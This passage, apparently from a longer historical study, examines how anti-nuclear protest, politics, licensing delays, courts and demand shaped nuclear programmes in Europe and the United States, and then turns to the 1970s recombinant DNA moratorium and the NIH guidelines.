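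The best evidence on how protest could divide politicians, which the statistics do not show, comes from France and West Germany. Kolb gave the two countries' movements the same score for strength, the highest in his sample. The movements had developed together. French campaigners set the example in the early 1970s, and in 1975 some of them crossed the Rhine to help occupy a building site at Wyhl. According to the historian Tompkins, activists in Alsace and Baden saw their joint protests as a reconciliation of France and Germany from below.

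A utility wanted to build a reactor at Wyhl, a village in Baden. A few hundred people occupied the site early in 1975, police removed them, and several thousand reoccupied it a few days later. They stayed for most of the year, until the utility, the state government and the protesters informally agreed on a moratorium. The plant was never built. The national parties nonetheless kept nuclear power out of the federal election campaign of autumn 1976 because they saw that it divided their own supporters.

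They could not keep this up for long. Shortly after the election the authorities licensed a reactor at Brokdorf, near Hamburg, and announced the licence only once the builders had moved in. *ATOMKRAFT—NEIN DANKE*, an account in the movement magazine Science for the People, dates this to 26 October 1976, when people woke up to find fences and bulldozers on the site, and puts the crowd on the following Saturday at over 6,000. Two weeks later, according to Kolb, 10,000 people came, and large groups of them broke through the barriers and fought the police.

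Brokdorf made nuclear power a national issue. State branches of the two governing parties, the Social Democrats and the liberal Free Democrats, began to adopt anti-nuclear platforms, and a moratorium on new plants gained considerable support in both parties. In December 1977 the government changed the goal of its energy programme from as much nuclear power as possible to as much as necessary. It also made new licences depend on a credible plan for the waste. The authorities issued no construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982.

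France's equivalent of Brokdorf was Creys-Malville, east of Lyon, where a group of state-backed European energy companies was building a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more fuel than it uses. About 20,000 people demonstrated there in July 1976. A year later between 40,000 and 60,000 came, more than had come to Brokdorf in 1976, and one demonstrator died in a battle with the police. The government made no changes, and the movement lost much of its credibility and never fully recovered.

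Kolb attributes the different results to the parties. The French Socialists were the movement's most likely allies, but they were divided and treated nuclear power mainly as a question of who should own the industry and take the profits. France's electoral system also protected the large parties from small ones. In West Germany, parties won seats in proportion to their share of the vote if they received at least 5 per cent. In June 1978, anti-nuclear lists won less than 4 per cent in Hamburg and Lower Saxony, but they helped to push the Free Democrats, who shared power in Bonn, below 5 per cent and out of both state parliaments.

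This sequence is better evidence than the correlations because the party branches changed their positions only after Brokdorf. But it still compares only two countries. France had one state-owned electricity company backed by the government's credit, while West Germany had several utilities that had to deal with state governments. That difference alone might have kept the French programme going through much more disagreement.

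The German success was also limited, because the protests did far more to prevent future reactors than to stop the ones people had protested against. Builders finished almost all the projects they had begun before the rupture of 1975–77, usually after long struggles, but started and completed only three more afterwards. Lawsuits delayed several plants, but Kitschelt noted in 1986 that no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a nuclear licence. Brokdorf itself opened in 1986 and ran until the end of 2021.

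### Denmark and Austria

Denmark's opponents of nuclear power got more than they first asked for. In 1973 one of the country's two main utilities announced plans for a first reactor, and the government supported them. The opponents' umbrella group, known by its Danish initials OOA, called for a public debate before any decision. At first only two small left-wing parties backed it, but parliament agreed to postpone the decision and pay for an information campaign. In August 1976, after opinion polls showed him how strong the opposition was, Prime Minister Anker Jørgensen declared that Denmark would introduce nuclear power only with broad public support. Parliament formally gave up the option in the mid-1980s.

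In Denmark, opinion does seem to have come first, although the surveys differ. The polls that Prime Minister Jørgensen saw recorded strong opposition, while the 1978 survey used by Koopmans and Duyvendak found slightly more supporters than opponents. Kolb reports that two series of Danish polls gave quite different levels but the same trend. The polls Jørgensen saw matter more for explaining his decision than what the public actually thought. He also had very little to lose, because his government had not poured any concrete and a delay of a year or two cost almost nothing.

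Austria had already spent nearly all the money needed for its nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, which was finished when voters rejected starting it in November 1978. The result was 50.47 to 49.53 per cent, a margin of about 30,000 votes, so the outcome would have been different if some 15,000 of the more than three million voters had changed sides.

The governing Social Democrats had called the referendum and expected to win it. The conservative People's Party took no official position, but most of its leaders, including its chairman, argued publicly for a No. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he might resign if he lost. This gave conservative voters a reason to vote against this reactor even if they had no objection to reactors in general. Kolb calls the result a sort of accident and thinks the opponents would very probably have lost without the conservative leaders.

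Austria's opponents of nuclear power were of moderate strength, and the public was evenly divided. The Zwentendorf plant would have opened if the government had not called a referendum, so the case does not prove that a movement can stop a plant however much has been spent on it. But the opponents had campaigned for years, and without them there would have been no controversy to put to a vote. A quarrel between the two main parties then decided the result, which went against the plant by about one percentage point. Within weeks, parliament passed a lasting ban on nuclear power.

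### Chernobyl and the fossil-fuel industry

In the main rival explanation, the movements played a much smaller part. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, argue that coal and oil interests used the fear that followed Chernobyl to turn governments against a competitor. They followed the number of operating reactors in 34 countries and found that its growth dropped sharply after 1986. In the 15 democracies, the average country added between 0.7 and 1.2 fewer reactors a year than before, depending on the method. In the other 19 countries, the drop was at most 0.3 reactors a year.

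One test of the fossil-fuel industry's influence on American politics used more than 37,000 votes that members of Congress cast on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Before Chernobyl, members who received more fossil-fuel money were no less likely than others to vote for nuclear power. After the accident they were less likely to, and the shift was concentrated in close votes. Newspapers that carried more fossil-fuel advertising also printed more anti-nuclear articles after the accident. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but not to speak about other public safety issues.

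An earlier version of the argument, which Qian (2023) describes in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, relied on construction delays and on the finding that democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves slowed down more. The July 2024 draft, still marked as preliminary, relies mainly on American and British politics.

Its weak point is timing, because American reactor orders had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, let alone Chernobyl. Utilities ordered no reactors between 1978 and the 2000s, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Kolb's figure of 40 per cent for the United States also covers only the years before Chernobyl.

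Makarin and colleagues could miss this because they counted reactors in operation, and a reactor takes many years to build. If utilities ordered ten reactors a year, each took ten years to build, and all orders stopped in 1978, the number in operation would keep rising by ten a year until 1988 and then stop rising. Anyone looking only at that number would search for a cause in the late 1980s. The American total followed a similar pattern, peaking at about 112 in 1990 as utilities finished the last of their old orders. West Germany's gap in licences from 1977 to 1982 would likewise lower the number of reactors in operation some years after Chernobyl.

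There is also evidence against the theory that domestic coal and oil producers caused the cuts to nuclear programmes. If they had, countries that imported most of their energy should have cut less, but Kolb found no relation between a country's dependence on imported energy and the size of its cuts. Kitschelt had rejected a similar theory in 1986 because Sweden and West Germany had both retreated from nuclear power despite having comparatively weak energy industries.

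The theory is better at explaining why nobody in the United States placed new orders for three decades, which the order dates leave open. Slow growth in demand explains a pause, but not such a long one, and hostile votes in Congress may have helped to prolong it. The oil industry and the anti-nuclear movement were also not always separate. Makarin and colleagues mention that the head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield gave $200,000 in 1970 to Friends of the Earth, which opposed nuclear power. Richer allies may therefore account for part of a campaign's success, though one donation doesn't make a movement a front for the oil industry.

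The accident had very uneven effects, which suggests that a movement had to be in place already to make use of it. Koopmans and Duyvendak counted protests in four countries and found that they soared in West Germany. A campaign against a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel at Wackersdorf in Bavaria had drawn 80,000 people to a demonstration there less than a month before the accident, so organisers already had supporters and a plant to oppose. The Swiss held a few large demonstrations against a planned reactor at Kaiseraugst. The French movement was already marginal and barely reacted. At one point Germans were demonstrating in Saarbrücken against the French plant at Cattenom while the French did not protest against it.

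Dutch protesters did not react either, but their government, which was about to choose sites for two new reactors, postponed the decision with an election only weeks away. The Swiss government put off Kaiseraugst in October. An accident could therefore stop a project without a large protest, at least where politicians had learned from earlier campaigns that the subject was politically risky. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* sensibly concludes that the accident was one factor among several.

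### Which bans have lasted

Governments now face pressure to return to nuclear power, which tests whether the cuts in nuclear programmes will last. Weibezahn (2026) lists Russia's war in Ukraine, the war on Iran and extreme weather among the crises that have brought nuclear power back into debate. Isachenkov (2026), in *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again*, reports on countries returning to it.

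| Country | Decision against nuclear power | What has happened since |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Austria | Referendum and law, 1978 | Ban stands, and has been part of the constitution since 1999 |
| Denmark | Parliamentary decision, mid-1980s | No reactors; the government ordered a study of small reactors in 2025 |
| Germany | Phase-out laws, 2002 and 2011 | Last three reactors closed in April 2023 |
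| Italy | Referendums, 1987 and 2011 | No reactors since 1990; the government proposed a law in 2025 to allow new ones |
| Taiwan | Government policy from 2016 | Last reactor closed in May 2025; a vote to restart it that August won a majority but fell short of the required number |
| Sweden | Referendum, 1980, with closure due by 2010 | Reversed; parliament allowed replacement reactors in 2010 and lifted the remaining limits in 2023 |
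| Belgium | Law of 2003, with closure due by 2025 | Repealed in May 2025, after most of the seven reactors had closed or were about to |
| Japan | Government plan of 2012 to end use in the 2030s | Abandoned; utilities had restarted 15 reactors by early 2026 |

Sweden, Belgium and Japan reversed their decisions to close nuclear plants while they still had reactors that could run. The closures were set for a later date, so a new majority could cancel them with a vote. Germany and Italy closed their plants. Some German politicians call the phase-out a mistake, but demolition crews have been taking the plants apart, and a change of policy would now mean ordering new ones and waiting a decade or more. Sunk costs now make the closures hard to reverse, just as they made reactors hard for opponents to stop in the 1970s. Taiwan will test this, because its last plant closed recently enough to restart.

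Movements do not fully explain the decisions in the table. Japan's followed directly from the Fukushima disaster in March 2011. Germany's went back further, to a first phase-out agreed by the Social Democrats and the Greens, a party that had grown out of the anti-nuclear movement, when they governed together. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed the decision within months, after Fukushima. Two weeks after the disaster, the Greens won the leadership of a German state for the first time, in Baden-Württemberg, where people had occupied the site at Wyhl 36 years earlier.

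Even a reversal rarely gives a country the reactors it would otherwise have had. Belgium's repeal did not reopen the reactors that had already shut. The Dutch government is planning new reactors again, but they would not turn the 60 per cent in Kolb's table into a mere delay, because a reactor ordered in the 1970s would by now be near the end of its working life. If the Netherlands or Denmark builds one in the 2030s, the opponents of the 1970s will have delayed nuclear power by longer than the plants they stopped were expected to run.

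## Project records: how delay turned into cancelled reactors

In 1967 the Northern Indiana Public Service Company ordered a reactor for Bailly, a site near the Lake Michigan dunes. The construction permit took 45 months because opponents fought it through hearings and appeals. They won no substantive change to the permit but took the case to court, and judges halted the work more than once. The expected cost rose from $177 per kilowatt of capacity in January 1968 to $693 in April 1976. The company cancelled the project in 1981 with almost nothing built.

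The opponents of Bailly appear to have stopped a reactor without winning the argument about it. An objection delays the project, and during the delay interest and prices rise and regulators ask for design changes. The plant becomes more expensive, demand for electricity turns out lower than the owner had forecast, and the owner cancels. *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries* (Delmas and Heiman, 2001) reports that American utilities cancelled 134 reactors between 1970 and 1989, after spending more than $15 billion on them. A national total such as Kolb's programme deviation counts all these cancellations alike, but the schedules that utilities and regulators kept for each project make it possible to check each step between objection and cancellation.

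Bailly's own figures are a reason for caution about attributing its rising cost to the opposition. Its expected cost multiplied by 3.9, but the average for all reactors ordered in 1967 multiplied by 3.6 over the same years, from $148 to $539 per kilowatt, although few of the others had faced such a bitter fight. These figures come from *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978), a California Institute of Technology (Caltech) study that collected cost estimates for every American reactor.

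### How much time objectors added

*Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979) examined why reactors were delayed. Ehrlich wrote it for the Congressional Budget Office, which does research for the US Congress. Lawmakers were considering a bill to speed up licensing because planning and building a reactor took 10 to 11 years, up from 6 or 7 a decade earlier. Ehrlich counted any time beyond a project's target date as delay, then looked for what the project had lacked: labour, materials, money, competent management or government approval. He studied 24 projects that had received construction permits by the end of 1977, and 84 reactors under construction in August of that year. When the reason for a delay was unclear from the records, he telephoned the utility or the regulator.

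The 24 licensing cases took an average of 10 months longer than the 21-month target. Ehrlich attributed about six months of delay to public participation and about six months to safety and environmental questions that the regulator and the utility had trouble settling. These delays overlap because intervenors (citizens or groups that formally take part in a licensing case) often raised the questions that the regulator's staff then had to answer.

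The six-month figure is uncertain because it could be the average delay for all 24 projects or only for the 6 that, in Ehrlich's breakdown, were held up by hearings and interventions. If it is the average for those six, the average for all 24 is a month and a half. If it is the average for all 24, those six must have lost about two years each, unless informal settlements account for some of the time. Ehrlich says that many disputes ended informally, and that the effect of public participation is often understated for that reason.

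Montgomery and Quirk compared permits that somebody contested with permits that nobody did.

| Year of application | Uncontested: months (cases) | Contested: months (cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1966 | 8.7 (7) | 13.8 (6) |
| 1967 | 13.7 (10) | 13.0 (11) |
| 1968 | 16.0 (5) | 31.3 (4) |
| 1969 | 41.0 (1) | 25.0 (8) |
| 1970 | 28.3 (3) | 40.8 (9) |

Among permit applications made in 1970, contested ones took about a year longer than uncontested ones. But even uncontested permits took almost 20 months longer than in 1966. Utilities had ordered 52 reactors in 1966 and 1967, and the regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, did not have enough staff to review them. Opponents may also have caused some of this general slowdown, since officials who expect a fight take longer to prepare. Objections therefore added time, but probably accounted for less than half of the increase in licensing time over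 those years.

### What a month cost

Ehrlich worked out the price of a month's delay for a reactor of 1,100 megawatts due to open in 1987.

| Cost of one month's delay, $ million | Before the construction permit | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity from old oil-fired plants instead | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Inflation on work still to be done | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| Interest on money already spent | 0.25 | 5.4 |
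| Total | 8.9 | 10.6 |

At these rates, 18 months lost in licensing cost about $160 million and 18 months lost in construction about $191 million. Excluding replacement electricity, which is not part of the plant's price, the licensing delay cost $114 million. Ehrlich's example reactor cost $1.32 billion, or $1.2 million per megawatt, so the delay added about 9 per cent to its price, the same figure he gives. He estimates that this would raise the price of the plant's electricity by about 7 per cent.

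An increase of 7 per cent would hurt a utility but make few reactors unviable, and the true burden was smaller. Ehrlich assumed inflation of 7 per cent a year, which accounts for $110 million of the $114 million. He concedes that this part need not be a real loss, because customers would later pay for the plant in dollars that had lost value at the same rate. The cost of replacement electricity depends on a guess about oil prices, and ranges from zero if the real price of crude stays flat to $8 million a month if it rises quickly and the old plants are expensive to run.

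The two stages differ most in interest charges, which are $250,000 a month before the permit and more than twenty times as much afterwards. Holding up a permit therefore does the owner little financial harm compared with stopping work on a half-built plant. But the owner of a half-built plant also has the most reason to finish it.

### Rules that applied to every reactor

Montgomery and Quirk seem to contradict Ehrlich. They found that the cost per kilowatt of newly opened reactors rose by 136 per cent between 1972 and 1976, while general increases in construction prices and interest rates would have explained a rise of about 60 per cent. For the years before 1970, they blame bottlenecks such as strikes, late deliveries of pressure vessels and an overworked regulator. For the years after 1970, they mostly blame intervenors, whose success they call "generic rather than specific to individual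 plants".

No licensing board was known to have refused a permit, and intervenors rarely got a reactor moved or redesigned. But they did win changes to the rules. In 1971 opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland persuaded a federal appeals court that the Atomic Energy Commission had to weigh all the environmental effects of a reactor before licensing it. The plant went ahead, and its first reactor opened in 1975. But the ruling meant that every plant not yet running needed a new environmental statement, and by October 1972 the trade journal *Electrical World* counted 48 plants whose construction had fallen behind.

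Safety rules also affected plants across the industry. Ehrlich credits intervenors with first questioning whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work, and new requirements for those systems added about $4 million to the cost of a typical plant. The Atomic Energy Commission estimated that all the safety and environmental changes it ordered between 1971 and 1973 added $90 million to the cost of a 1,000-megawatt plant. At Ehrlich's rate, a six-month licensing delay cost $53 million, paid only by the owner of the delayed plant. The two sums are in dollars of different years, so the comparison is rough, but the rules clearly cost the industry far more than such a delay.

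The two studies disagree partly because they count different things. Ehrlich counts the months by which a project missed its target. If the regulator tightens a standard before a utility applies, the utility plans for the stricter design. The reactor costs more and takes longer to build, but it may still meet its target date, in which case Ehrlich's method records no delay. Montgomery and Quirk include such costs, but they cannot separate out the rules that the regulator would have adopted without opponents. They wrote a history of the industry because they thought the data too poor for a statistical test. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, the regulator imposed new fire rules that cost about $1 million per reactor, and it presumably would have done so without opponents. Not every intervenor opposed nuclear power, either. Small utilities and towns intervened to demand antitrust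 reviews, which Congress made compulsory in 1970.

In 1974 Irvin Bupp and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found, in a study that Montgomery and Quirk discuss, that reactors with long licensing periods cost more, while those that spent longer under construction did not. If interest and inflation had driven costs up, slow construction should have been expensive as well. More likely, a long licensing case was a sign of many design changes. So the second step in the chain holds, but mostly through redesign, most of which the regulator demanded of everyone. That would also explain why costs at Bailly, despite the fight there, grew hardly faster than elsewhere.

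### Falling demand and scarce money

American reactors ran much further behind schedule once construction had begun. The 84 in Ehrlich's sample were 26 months late on average when they were only about a quarter finished.

| Reason for construction delay | Average months |
| --- | --- |
| Lower forecasts of demand for electricity | 7.1 |
| Trouble raising money | 5.0 |
| Regulators, courts and referendums | 5.0 |
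| Project management | 4.7 |
| Labour and materials | 2.0 |
| Unknown | 2.3 |

Demand and finance together account for more than a year of delay, and the nuclear regulator for about two months. Four reactors at the Harris site in North Carolina slipped by an average of 54 months because the utility had cut its demand forecast. In the autumn of 1974 alone, lack of money delayed at least 19 reactors at 11 sites. Ehrlich concluded that about two-thirds of all delay had causes that no licensing reform could affect.

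He also warns that one cause can hide another. A utility that is short of money has no reason to hurry the regulator. At Catawba in South Carolina, the owner postponed two reactors for financial reasons. Otherwise, a dispute over emergency cooling would have delayed them. The table therefore records whichever obstacle delayed a project first.

The reasons for cancellation changed from year to year. According to Montgomery and Quirk, several utilities chose coal over nuclear in 1972 because of rising costs and construction delays. In 1973, environmental opposition played at least some part in seven cancellations. The recession and the jump in energy prices followed, and during 1974 utilities delayed 36 per cent of the reactors under construction, mostly by choice. New orders had exceeded cancellations by 32 in 1973, but in 1975 there were more cancellations than new orders.

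Delmas and Heiman argue that opponents also frightened lenders. An owner can't move a nuclear plant or use it for anything else, and the government may change the rules during the years of construction, so every lawsuit and new regulation made the investment riskier and raised the cost of borrowing. In France, where opponents had almost no access to the courts, the state utility cancelled only two plants. Ehrlich found little sign of the same effect in the United States. New York's utility regulator had reported in 1977 that investors treated the securities of nuclear and coal-burning utilities alike, and cared more about dividends and how generous the state regulator was. Fear of protesters does not explain the shortage of money in 1974, though lenders may well have become more nervous after Three Mile Island.

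One campaign directly affected the owners' finances. In 1976 Missouri voters barred utilities from charging customers for power plants still under construction. The Union Electric Company then had to find other funding for its two reactors at Callaway, and it postponed both. It cancelled the second before the first opened in 1984.

### The courts in West Germany

West German authorities licensed reactors in stages, and residents could sue over each stage. Kolb treats the courts, disruption and public opinion as the three ways protest could change nuclear policy. Judged by final verdicts, the lawsuits achieved almost nothing.

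At Wyhl, where protesters had occupied the site, an administrative court in Freiburg struck down the licence in 1977 because the design had no concrete shield against a bursting pressure vessel. A higher court reversed this in 1982, and the Federal Administrative Court sided with the utility in 1985. But in 1983 the state premier, Lothar Späth, had announced that the region would not need the reactor for another ten years. The plant was never built, partly because the need for it shrank during the litigation. At Brokdorf, courts stopped construction for about four years, largely because there was no plan for the waste. Changes in demand did not stop that project, and the plant went ahead.

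Even rulings that favoured the industry could make licensing stricter. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law under which the authorities had licensed a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, but required safety precautions to keep up with the latest science. A design that satisfied officials at one stage might therefore need changes by the next. Officials who expected a lawsuit also had good reason to document everything and ask more of applicants.

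The exception is Mülheim-Kärlich, near Koblenz. The builders had moved the reactor building about 70 metres because of a geological fault, and regulators issued the first licence in 1975 without properly assessing the new position. The Federal Administrative Court annulled that licence in September 1988, when the plant had been in commercial operation for about a year, and the plant never ran again. Courts struck down a replacement licence in the 1990s. When the owner, RWE, dropped its claims in the phase-out agreement of 2000, the government let it generate 107 billion kilowatt-hours at other reactors in return. That was roughly ten years of Mülheim-Kärlich's output, so other reactors generated some of the nuclear power that the plaintiffs had stopped there.

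The industry could also partly solve the problem of slow licensing. The last three reactors that West German utilities began, in 1982, shared one design, so the authorities could settle many questions for all three at once. Each took about six years to build. The utilities then ordered no more, which suggests that slow procedures were no longer the main obstacle by the 1980s.

### Do more veto points mean slower building?

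Benson (2022), in *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, tested whether completed reactors around the world took longer to build in countries that give local bodies and courts more power. The reasoning is that people near a plant bear most of the risk while the benefits spread across the country, so local governments have a motive to obstruct construction and, in a decentralised country, the means. Earlier comparisons could not separate delays caused by politics from delays caused by complicated designs, so Benson included details of each reactor's design, such as the coolant pressure and the type of containment building.

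Among reactors of similar design, those in a country one standard deviation more decentralised than another took about 9.5 per cent longer to build, or eight months for a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor. But the link disappeared in the strictest check, which compared only reactors of the same model. Benson suggests that design differences missing from the data, especially in safety systems, may have caused the delays, or that the check may be too demanding. Utilities have built many models in only one country or a few similar ones, which leaves little to compare.

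The eight-month figure is therefore weak evidence. It also misses earlier delays, because Benson starts counting when builders pour the first concrete, after most of the hearings are over. The data cover only finished reactors, so they omit any project that opponents delayed until the owner cancelled it.

### How one cancellation fed the next protest

Cancellations may also have led to more protest. *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism* (Piazza and Perretti, 2019) tracked 237 planned American reactors, 108 of which utilities cancelled, and matched them with anti-nuclear protests reported in the *New York Times* between 1960 and 1995. Each cancellation within 100 miles of a county was associated with 27 per cent more anti-nuclear protest there. Each completed reactor was associated with 14 per cent less, and with slightly more protest about other issues.

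The main example is Montague, Massachusetts, where a farmer named Sam Lovejoy wrecked the weather tower at a proposed nuclear site in 1974 and turned himself in. The utility postponed the plant indefinitely in 1975. A year later Lovejoy and others founded the Clamshell Alliance against the reactors at Seabrook, New Hampshire, where police arrested more than 1,400 people at a demonstration in 1977. Protests then spread to two older plants nearby that had caused no controversy before.

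The percentages are based on only 341 such protests, all that the newspaper reported in 35 years. They are also correlations, and Three Mile Island may explain part of them because the accident prompted protests around the time utilities were cancelling many reactors. The result did, however, survive a check that allowed for differences between years. The loop is plausible because campaigners could take heart from a cancellation whoever had caused it, so even a slump they had done little to bring about could strengthen their movement. Montague's owner postponed the plant just after the worst of the money shortage, but people in New England saw the postponement as a victory.

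Companies also learned from defeats. Pacific Gas & Electric dropped a reactor at Bodega Bay in California in 1964 after a six-year fight. It then promised the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, that it would leave the Nipomo Dunes alone in exchange for the club's support for a plant at Diablo Canyon. Other opponents fought that plant for most of 20 years, but both reactors opened in the mid-1980s.

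### When delay is enough

An owner deciding whether to finish a reactor should ignore the money already spent and compare the cost of finishing with what the completed plant will be worth. For example, delay and redesign might raise the cost of all remaining work on Ehrlich's $1.32 billion reactor by 9 per cent above inflation.

| | Left to spend without delay | Left to spend after delay | If the plant is worth $1.4 billion | If it is worth $0.8 billion |
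| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing built | $1.32 billion | $1.44 billion | Delay stops it | Cancelled either way |
| 40 per cent built | $0.79 billion | $0.86 billion | Finished either way | Delay stops it |

Delay changes the outcome only where the plant was already barely worth finishing, which in theory is a narrow range of conditions. An owner who has spent nothing reaches that point while the market is still fairly good, but one who is 40 per cent of the way through reaches it only after the plant's value has collapsed.

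Seabrook is a good example because its two reactors had the same owners, regulators and opponents. The owners stopped work on the second in 1984, when it was about a quarter built. They finished the first in 1986 and got it running in 1990, even though the largest owner had gone bankrupt in between. Callaway also ended up with only one of its two planned reactors.

Delay also affects how many reactors owners can still cancel cheaply when prospects worsen. At the end of 1974, as demand forecasts were falling, 67 American reactors were waiting for construction permits. Their owners had applied for 42 of those permits that year. The other 25 or so had been waiting longer, and most of them would already have been under construction if permits had been issued as quickly as in 1966. Slow licensing therefore accounts for at most about 25 of the reactors that were still cheap to cancel at that date,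 and opponents had caused only part of the delay.

Electricity use had been doubling every decade. If it had kept doubling, the owners of those 25 reactors would probably have built most of them a few years late, and the opponents would have won only a delay. Because demand fell short of that trend, the delay gave owners time to learn, before they had paid for the plants, that they did not need them.

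## Archives and memoirs: the recombinant DNA moratorium

Opponents of American reactors unintentionally gave some owners time to learn that they did not need their plants. In July 1974 a group of biologists deliberately asked for a delay, to find out whether recombinant DNA, a new laboratory technique, was dangerous. Their moratorium lasted seven months, and the strict rules that followed stayed in force until the end of 1978. By then the argument had reached a city council, Congress and the courts.

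Recombinant DNA technology moves genes from one species into another. Bacteria often carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, apart from their main chromosome. A researcher cuts a plasmid open with an enzyme, mixes it with DNA from a fly, a frog or a person, and puts the joined loop into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene every time it divides. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* notes that nobody was making cells that were half bacterium and half frog. The added DNA was usually less than a thousandth of the bacterium's own.

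Most recombinant DNA researchers used *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a species that lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* warned that a gene for drug resistance, or a piece of a tumour virus, could leave the laboratory inside such a bacterium and spread among people, animals or plants, perhaps even making cancer more common.

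### A pause with an end built in

Postponing two types of experiment was the first of the letter's four recommendations. The signatories also advised colleagues to think carefully before joining any animal DNA to bacterial DNA, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to appoint a committee to study the risks and write rules, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They accepted that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. But anyone who agreed to wait knew roughly how long the wait would be and what would end it, which probably made it easier to agree.

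The meeting drew about 150 scientists from 15 countries to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the letter but now wanted everyone to get on with their experiments. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, the historian Matthew Cobb (2025) writes that Watson heckled that they could not even measure the risks. By Cobb's account, the participants eventually accepted rules because they feared that the federal government would impose harsher ones. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended, recalls in a report by Michigan Public (2025) that they were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work".

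The agreement might easily have failed. Cobb's *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* suggests that the immunologist Niels Jerne, who apparently missed the meeting because of illness, could have strengthened Watson's side and undermined the consensus.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out what the participants had agreed. Most experiments could go ahead if the safeguards matched the estimated risk. The safeguards should be strictest at the start and loosen as knowledge improved. A few experiments still had to wait, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with genes for toxins. The main new idea was to weaken the bacteria so that they would die if they escaped.

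### How the guidelines worked

NIH's advisory committee first met the day after Asilomar and agreed on draft rules in December 1975. Donald Fredrickson, who had become NIH director that July, then insisted on a public hearing. He had no legal duty to hold one, and many scientists resented it. He announced the final guidelines on 23 June 1976.

Each permitted experiment needed two kinds of barrier. The first was physical, graded from P1 to P4. P1 meant the ordinary practice of a hospital laboratory. In a P3 laboratory the air flowed inwards, and in a P4 laboratory researchers worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

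The second barrier was biological. At level EK1, researchers used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually settle in the gut. For EK2, they had to alter the strain or its plasmid so that no more than about one in 100 million bacteria survived outside the laboratory, for instance by making the strain depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature. EK3 required an EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals or people.

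*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) lists the combinations. The strictest applied to "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher copies random fragments of an organism's entire DNA without knowing which genes they contain.

| Source of the random fragments | Barriers required |
| --- | --- |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
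| Plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Frogs, fish and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates, including humans | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

A researcher who first purified a harmless fragment to 99 per cent could drop one level on either scale. In January 1977 NIH had not yet approved any EK3 strains, so anyone who wanted to copy random DNA from adult human tissue needed one of the country's few P4 laboratories.

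Six kinds of experiment were off limits altogether:

- using DNA from dangerous microbes, such as the Lassa and yellow fever viruses, or from some tumour viruses;
- copying genes for very strong poisons, such as botulinum toxin and snake venom;
- making plant diseases more virulent or able to attack more species;
- giving microbes resistance to a useful drug if they do not acquire it naturally;
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA outdoors;
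- growing more than 10 litres of a culture known to make a harmful product, unless the committee made an exception.

NIH enforced these rules through its funding. Grant applicants had to estimate the hazard of their experiments, a biohazard committee at their own institution certified the laboratory, and NIH's reviewers checked both. Other federal agencies adopted the same rules for the research they funded. Companies were free to ignore them, but Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that most chose to comply. After Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried the technique on two patients abroad without permission in 1980, NIH penalised him on his existing grants and on new applications for three years.

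### A city reviews the risk

On the day Fredrickson announced the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether the research should take place there. Harvard University was planning a special laboratory for it, some Harvard biologists objected, and a local weekly had run an exposé. Ann Arbor, Michigan, had tried to regulate the research earlier, but Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, considers the Cambridge dispute the most energetic and visible. The dispute also shifted the debate from how to run national research to what a laboratory owes its neighbours. According to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Mayor Alfred Vellucci asked Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople.

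Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the council voted 5–4 at a second hearing on 7 July for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The council later extended the moratorium into February 1977. It also asked for a citizens' review board. Cambridge's city manager (1976) told the council that he had rejected filling the board with supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens. He chose seven residents who knew nothing about recombinant DNA, including a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, a nun who worked as a nurse, and a professor of urban policy, Sheldon Krimsky.

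The board ran itself like a jury. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. It decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with a few additions. Cambridge Day attributes this partly to the more polished argument of the scientists in favour and partly to the existing data, which supported them.

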